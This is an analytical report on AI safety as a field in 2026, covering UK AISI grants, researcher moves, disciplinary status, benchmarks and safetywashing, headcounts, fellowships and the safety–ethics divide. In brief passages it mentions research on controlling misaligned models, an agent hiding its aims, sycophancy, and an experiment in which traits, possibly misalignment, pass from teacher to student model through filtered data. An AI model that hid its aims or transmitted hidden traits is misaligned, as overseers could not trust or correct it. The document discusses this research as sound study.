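Governments can reduce the field's dependence on a few donors by paying academics directly. UK AISI has run three grant programmes. The earliest, for "systemic" safety, supports research on protecting hospitals, financial markets and other services where people use AI. The largest, the Alignment Project, funds research on alignment and on controlling models that may be misaligned. The figures below come from UK AISI's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*, *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* and *The Alignment Project*.

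| | Systemic safety grants | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Total | At most £4 million for the first 20 projects | £27 million |
| Size of each grant | Up to £200,000 | £50,000 to £1 million |
| Applications | More than 300 | More than 800, from 466 institutions in 42 countries |
| Shortlisted | 82 | 101 |
| Projects chosen | 20 | 60 |

In both programmes, fewer than one in twelve applications succeeded. For the systemic grants, more than 150 outside reviewers drew up the shortlist, an expert panel assessed it, and UK AISI made the final choice. For the Alignment Project, the institute assessed every proposal on criteria including relevance, feasibility and the team's ability. Its staff then helped shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board judged the full proposals.

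The third programme, the Challenge Fund, had £5 million for AI security research, according to the UK government. UK AISI's *Grants* lists £50,000 to £200,000 per project, so the fund would cover 25 to 100 projects.

The systemic grants funded varied work, including Carl Macrae's project at the University of Nottingham to develop ways of investigating and learning from AI safety incidents, and the Coventry study of generated driving data. The Alignment Project supports the Stanford research on misalignment and preferences. It also funds Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, two economists who study rules and incentives, to work out how to govern AI systems. One of their questions is whether making a system forget certain things could improve its behaviour, an option that designers of human institutions do not have.

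These awards weaken the insularity argument somewhat. UK AISI says it deliberately chose topics that the AI safety community currently underrates, and few of the economists and physicists it supports would need a forum's approval to be taken seriously. The sums are also significant, given that Open Philanthropy spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Older donors had also funded university research. Open Philanthropy's $16.6 million round of grants in April 2022 included interpretability research at Stanford, Princeton and Toronto, according to Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*. Surya Ganguli of Stanford received money in that round and again from the Alignment Project.

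Some of the Alignment Project's money also comes from companies. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business contributed too. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, sits on the project's advisory board, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). The government announced OpenAI's contribution together with the first awards, which suggests that the company had little chance to influence them. Applicants in any later round, however, would know when they applied that OpenAI was helping to fund the project.

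Grants can also undermine the long-term research that makes universities useful. The institute pays recipients monthly in arrears once they report on agreed milestones, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. This protects taxpayers but is awkward for a mathematician who cannot say when a proof will be finished. In February 2026 the government promised a second round of grants that summer. UK AISI later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. This uncertainty makes it hard for a professor to promise a student several years of support.

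The Alignment Project also offers more computing power than academics can usually get, and advice from the institute's researchers. Both help with experiments on released models, but the published terms do not include access to unreleased ones.

### Moves between universities, companies and institutes

Companies can offer academics better pay and newer models, and many academics have accepted their offers. The exact number of safety researchers who have moved is unknown. *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (2026) covers almost 220,000 professors and identifies 12,207 moves between universities, but it does not track anyone after they leave academia, as a professor moving from Stanford to OpenAI would. The study also excludes joint appointments, which are common among the people who run the Alignment Journal.

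- **Geoffrey Irving** worked at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind before becoming UK AISI's chief scientist. He has since left to co-found Resolution, a non-profit that uses automation for alignment research.
- **Daniel Murfet** was a mathematician with a permanent post at the University of Melbourne and now heads research at Timaeus, where he studies how neural networks learn.
- **Jacob Tsimerman**, who won a 2026 Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, is a professor at the University of Toronto and also works on OpenAI's safety team.
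- **Ben Van Roy** leads a team at Google DeepMind as well as his research at Stanford.

A joint post at a university and an AI company can let an academic study current models closely and teach students what they learn. But the company may restrict what the academic publishes, and readers of a paper on its models need to know about the connection.

*Pathways to AGI* (2026) finds that safety researchers leaving OpenAI have tended to join Anthropic or start new ventures, and warns that their discoveries will have little direct effect on OpenAI's models. The pattern has exceptions, such as Dylan Scandinaro's move to OpenAI. Methods can also spread without researchers changing employers, as learning from human preferences did.

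A professor's departure for a company is harder to make up for, because many students now want to work on AI safety and need supervisors. A professor who stayed might have trained a dozen more researchers.

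## Whether AI safety is a distinct discipline

AI safety has few if any university departments of its own, so most students who find a supervisor in it will take a degree in another subject, usually computer science. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) still think it clearly qualifies as a discipline, which they define as any recognisably cohesive group of researchers with a common subject. But research on chess programs would also meet that definition, and sociologists have developed stricter ones.

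In 1983 Thomas Gieryn coined the term "boundary-work" for the ways scientists describe their work to set it apart from other work and win authority or money. One of his examples was the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who stressed science's practical uses when comparing it with religion and its purity when comparing it with engineering. Andrew Abbott argued in 1988 that professions compete for "jurisdiction", or recognised control over a type of work, which they can gain through the law, public opinion or everyday workplace practice.

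The case for AI safety as a distinct discipline can draw on both ideas. It needs five premises:

1. AI safety has problems of its own.
2. Its researchers share methods for working on them.
3. People can train for it and find posts in it.
4. It has venues where specialists judge one another's work.
5. Outsiders recognise its specialists' authority over some task.

Medicine meets all five, so it makes a useful comparison.

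| Requirement | Medicine | AI safety in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Disease and injury | A few of its own, many shared with other fields |
| Methods | Diagnosis, clinical trials | Mostly borrowed, with some inventions |
| Training and posts | Medical schools, hospital jobs | Short fellowships, doctorates in other subjects, more than 1,000 jobs |
| Venues | Specialist journals and conferences | Forums, workshops and a new journal |
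| Authority | A licence that the law requires | Whatever an employer or government grants |

AI safety is a research field with its own community and jobs, but it is not yet a discipline in the stricter sense. It is weakest in venues and authority. Whether it has its own research problems depends on how one defines the field's scope.

### Which problems belong to AI safety

Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the simplest definition of AI safety. Under their "Safety Conception", a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI systems. Such harms include bias, loss of privacy and economic harm, as well as biological weapons and machines that escape human control. The definition excludes some research, such as work on who may legitimately hold power over AI or how AI could improve people's lives.

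They suspect many AI safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but use a narrower one in practice. Some researchers and organisations define the field in terms of catastrophes, especially human extinction. Others treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, so a project counts only if it uses engineering methods such as hazard identification and risk analysis.

| Research project | Any harm reduction | Catastrophes only | Engineering methods only |
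|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a car's software on snow-covered stop signs | In | Out | In |
| Asking whether very capable machines would seek power | In | In | Out |
| Proposing licences for the largest training runs | In | In | Out |
| Studying how chatbots spread misinformation | In | Usually out | Usually out |
| Explaining a loan decision purely out of respect for the applicant | Out | Out | Out |

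Harding and Kirk-Giannini judge the definitions by whether they explain why the accepted examples of AI safety research belong together, and whether using them would help to reduce harm.

For the first purpose, they argue that a focus on catastrophe would arbitrarily exclude much accepted work. Research on interpretability or jailbreaks concerns today's models and applies to small harms as well as large ones. A language model can produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, the contents of its training data. The engineering definition fails because it excludes theoretical work on whether machines would seek power, which has been central to the field from the beginning.

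For the second purpose, they imagine three research communities, each following one of the definitions. The community that ranks projects only by how much harm they are expected to prevent does best, because each of the others automatically ranks some useful projects lower. A focus on future catastrophes also forces researchers who experiment on current models to argue that their results will apply to later ones. Those who already worry about catastrophe are the most likely to make that argument, so the requirement is a form of gatekeeping.

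Critics might fear that the broad definition would take money from work on catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that this work would keep its priority if it prevented the most harm, though they suspect it doesn't.

The comparison of communities is less convincing than it looks because no real funder can rank every project correctly. A community that could would outperform one that ignores some projects, but somebody choosing between an audit of a hiring program and a study of deceptive models has little basis for estimating how much harm each would prevent. Specialists who know one subject well might choose better within it. The argument works better for deciding whom a government should consult, because listening to an extra expert takes little effort.

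A broad definition of AI safety also weakens the claim that the field is distinct. It could count a privacy lawyer, a labour economist and a brake engineer as AI safety researchers, even if they share no training and don't read the same papers. Such a definition may be a poor foundation for a discipline even if it is the best one for reducing harm.

Governments also disagree about what AI safety covers. Research on bias would fall outside the British institute's work but within that of the American AI consortium.

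### Methods and measures of progress

AI safety took many of its methods from other fields. Red-teaming has military origins, uplift studies resemble clinical trials, and safety cases come from older industries. The strongest candidates for methods specific to AI safety are those for supervising a system with more knowledge than its supervisor, a problem few other fields face.

In one proposal, called debate, an AI system defends its answer against challenges from another system, often a copy of itself, and a person decides which has the better argument. Proponents hope that people can judge such an exchange even when they could not have answered the question alone.

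Researchers test such methods with an arrangement called sandwiching, in which the model is more capable than its supervisor but less capable than an expert. For example, people without medical training might use debate to decide which of a model's medical answers to accept, and a specialist would then mark their decisions. As Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain, researchers hope that methods that succeed here will also work where no expert exists. Sandwiching cannot test whether they will, because it requires an expert to mark the decisions.

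A discipline should also be able to tell its own progress from everybody else's. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues questioned whether AI safety could. They gave many language models a general capability score, based on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and compared it with the models' results on safety benchmarks. The measure they used, Spearman's rank correlation, is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

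where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models have the same order on both lists except that the top two change places. Then Σ*d*² is 2 and ρ is 0.9, so the safety test reveals almost nothing that the capability score did not. If the models ranked first to fifth for capability come third, fifth, first, fourth and second for safety, ρ is −0.3, and the safety test is clearly measuring something else.

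Ren and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks, including a popular test of truthfulness, correlate strongly with general capability. They warned of "safetywashing", in which a company presents an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety. They proposed restricting AI safety research to goals that are measurably separate from general capability.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition suggests the reply that a chatbot that gives fewer false medical answers does less harm, even if it improved only because its developer made it larger. This is true, but it does not address the complaint about credit. If models would have become more truthful anyway as they grew, a donor who paid safety researchers to make them so may have achieved very little.

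Some later tests clearly measure something other than ability, since GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra each did worse than earlier models on some of them. But these results cover only a few models from one company, and nobody appears to have repeated the 2024 calculation on 2026 models. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, which repeats the charge of safetywashing, proposes benchmarks that require a model to both resist jailbreaks and treat social groups fairly. Such benchmarks could bring researchers together, but researchers would still need to check whether the scores track capability.

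### When a safety method becomes ordinary

Christiano and others developed reinforcement learning from human feedback to deal with a safety problem, but it is now standard practice in commercial AI, which makes it hard to classify as either safety research or general AI development.

One model gives each answer a score *r* that predicts people's preferences, and the developer trains another to produce high-scoring answers. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

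*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

If A scores 3 and B scores 1, people should prefer A about 88 per cent of the time.

Nothing in the formula concerns safety. The model learns to give the answers people prefer, whether those are refusals of requests for weapons or cheerful replies. Defining the field by method would include all 1,777 preprints from 2025 on this and related techniques, while defining it by aim would include only some. Many projects also have more than one aim, since a company may want its chatbot to be both less insulting and easier to sell. Harding and Kirk-Giannini list the technique among research that prevents harm, and let a project belong to several disciplines.

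Whether to include work on human feedback affects any count of the field's work. Leaving it out would remove almost two-fifths of the company safety papers that Delaney and colleagues found.

In Abbott's terms, AI safety researchers lost jurisdiction over a task once it became routine. Established professions also often hand over routine work and keep the difficult cases. Statistics, for example, is still a discipline even though biologists and economists calculate their own averages. AI safety researchers still study what goes wrong with human feedback, such as sycophancy, and what to do when people cannot judge a model's answers.

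The field's distinctness would be under greater threat if every successful method left in the same way, because only unsolved problems would ever remain in AI safety. Philosophy has survived losing physics and psychology in a similar way, but it has departments and permanent posts to rely on.

### How many people work in the field

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the field had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers in September 2025, with about 600 in technical work and 500 in other work, such as policy and advocacy. The compiler listed 67 active technical organisations and 49 others, looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and made what the post calls an intuitive guess at each organisation's staff numbers.

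The same compiler had estimated 400 people in 2022, of whom 300 were technical. An increase from 300 to 604 technical staff in three years is growth of about 26 per cent a year, but this is probably too high because the later list included organisations that the earlier one missed. A curve fitted to the new data gives 21 per cent for technical staff. This may be too low because the calculation assumes that each organisation has always been its present size. It counts Google DeepMind, for instance, as having had 30 safety researchers since 2010.

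Readers reported both undercounts and overcounts in the list. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at about 18, compared with 10 on the list. One version listed 50 technical workers at UK AISI, though the institute counts more than 100. A reader at another research centre thought the centre's figure was too high, because most of its staff studied AI questions unrelated to catastrophe. Another reader noticed that each revision had raised the figures for past years, and suggested that the true current technical count might be 50 to 100 per cent higher than listed, or about 900 to 1,200 people.

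These corrections depend on a fairly narrow definition of the field. Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, the field would also include thousands of researchers who work on fairness and privacy, and engineers who make AI safe in cars and aircraft.

No comparable count for 2026 seems to exist. If technical work kept growing at 21 per cent a year and other work at the post's estimate of 30 per cent, the total would have reached about 1,400 by September 2026. This projection is based on uncertain figures.

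### Training by fellowship

People often enter the field through short research fellowships. MATS, an educational non-profit, runs one of the main programmes, mostly in Berkeley and London. Its autumn 2026 fellowship ran for ten weeks, with mentors from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI and non-profits such as Redwood. Fellows received $5,000 a month plus housing, meals and travel, and another $8,000 a month for computing. The programme moved to three cohorts a year in 2026 and added tracks on biosecurity and on founding organisations. Applicants do not need machine learning experience if they can show strong reasoning and promise as researchers.

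Anthropic has its own fellowship. In one project, fellows took a "teacher" model whose answers favoured owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the sequences, and its answers came to favour owls too. Misaligned behaviour could spread in the same way, even through rigorously filtered data, but only if both models came from the same base model. Fellows learn by doing such original research with an experienced mentor, much as doctoral students do, but in months instead of years.

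A review of hiring in the field estimated in spring 2026 that people would complete between 2,000 and 2,500 research fellowships that year, about twice the number of people estimated to work in the field in 2025. Some people attend several programmes, so the number of individuals must be lower. Many programmes accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants.

MATS reports that about 80 per cent of its earlier fellows went on to work in AI safety. Less prestigious programmes may do worse, especially as junior posts are becoming harder to get. Organisations lack senior researchers to supervise beginners, so they look for recruits who can already work alone.

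AI safety has jobs and strong competition for training places, but no common syllabus or examination. An employer therefore cannot assume that two former training fellows know the same things. One may have spent ten weeks studying the internal workings of models and the other studying export controls for chips.

### Conferences, journals and textbooks

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares research on AI safety with research on AI ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took 1,770 ethics papers from the complete proceedings of two annual conferences, AIES and FAccT. They found no peer-reviewed conference exclusively for AI safety, so they started with 383 papers from an earlier review and added 1,397 from the publications of 35 organisations and a number of individual researchers.

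Their selection also involved boundary-work, because they excluded papers about a single application, such as safe AI for electrical grids. Under this rule, many papers from SAFECOMP's workshop on AI safety engineering would not count as AI safety.

Safety researchers publish at the large machine-learning conferences and their workshops, but reviewers there may specialise in other subjects. The new Alignment Journal should help with this for papers on alignment theory, but not for most capability evaluations. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which covers both safety and ethics, held its second conference in 2026.

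AI safety also has textbooks. The best-known online one is *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, from the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco. A student who learned the subject from it would expect safety and ethics researchers to work together.

### The divide between safety and ethics research

Research papers seldom combine AI safety and AI ethics, according to *Mind the Gap!*. Its two researchers started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They selected papers using 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to check the relevance of each, which left 6,442. They scored these papers from 0 (pure ethics) to 1 (pure safety). A paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword, for example, scored 0.75. Only 609 papers, or 9.5 per cent, were mixed.

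The researchers then built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers, and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one group. The published percentages imply that about 46.9 per cent of collaborations linked two safety researchers, 36.2 per cent linked two ethics researchers and 16.9 per cent linked one of each. If people had kept the same number of collaborations but chosen partners regardless of subject, about 51 per cent would have stayed within a group.

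The separation is real, but the headline figure overstates it. About half of the 4,564 authors had used keywords from both subjects across their papers. The percentages are consistent only if the calculation excluded these authors or assigned each of them to one subject.

The evidence that the connections are fragile is weaker. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two groups, but the figure was still about 53 per cent when the researchers randomly reassigned the safety and ethics labels. Most co-author networks depend on a few prolific authors, whatever the subject. The study also does not compare safety and ethics with another pair of specialities, such as computer vision and machine translation, which might be just as far apart.

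Two complaints help explain the separation. Ethics researchers argue that attention to unlikely catastrophes takes money and talent away from work on harms that already affect marginalised people. Engineers object that demands for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into changes to a model. *Mind the Gap!* leaves both complaints unresolved and argues that the two fields need each other. It also claims that international safety reports largely neglect bias. This criticism fits the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* better than the January 2025 edition, which the paper uses as its example.

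Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways of dealing with the dispute. Each side can try to discredit the other, or refuse to engage with it. The two sides can also share conferences while pursuing separate agendas, which looks cooperative but leaves nobody responsible for problems that neither agenda covers. The fourth way, "critical bridging", is to state the disagreements openly and work together where interests overlap. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend starting with shared problems instead of trying to merge the two communities or their moral outlooks.

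They found such overlaps in transparency, reproducibility and inadequate governance. For instance, an auditor who suspects that a hiring model discriminates and a researcher who suspects that an agent is hiding its aims may both need to know what inside the model produced an answer. Both could use the same interpretability tools, even if they disagree about how likely human extinction is.

The proposal is modest and practical, but the comparison behind it is biased by how the papers were selected. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh chose the ethics papers by conference and many of the safety papers by organisation, so some of the differences in subject may reflect what particular laboratories study. The overlaps are more trustworthy because they appeared despite this selection method.

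### Authority without a licence

No government appears to require a licence or a particular qualification from the people who judge whether a frontier model is safe. In the United States, a licensed engineer generally has to approve the plans for a public bridge, and can lose the licence for doing it badly. OpenAI's head of safety can veto a training run, but that authority comes with the job, and OpenAI could take it away. Voluntary certificates exist for functional-safety engineers and for staff who manage AI compliance, but a company can release a model without employing anyone who holds one.

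AI safety specialists have had more success with public opinion, as the response to UK AISI's letter to the prime minister showed. But the institute also relies on people whose authority comes from other fields, such as the cybersecurity specialists who reviewed Zero Energy. Biologists can judge better than machine-learning researchers whether a model's instructions for making a virus would work.

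The new market for outside evaluators has made the question of which profession should do this work more urgent. The White House accord specifies no qualifications for evaluators, and Anthropic's first choice, Accenture, is a general consulting firm. The evaluators have proposed a ban on doing other significant business with the developer they evaluate. The ban would be good for customers, but it is also boundary-work, because it would exclude many large consultancies and favour specialist non-profits.

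Consultants, accountants and security specialists already have professional bodies and examinations, so they may meet any formal government requirement sooner than AI safety researchers. Legislators could protect AI safety researchers by creating a separate licence, but they would first have to decide what a competent evaluator needs to know, which is difficult while methods change so fast. A licensing exam written in 2024 might have tested whether candidates could show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but developers of the strongest models can now seldom use that argument.
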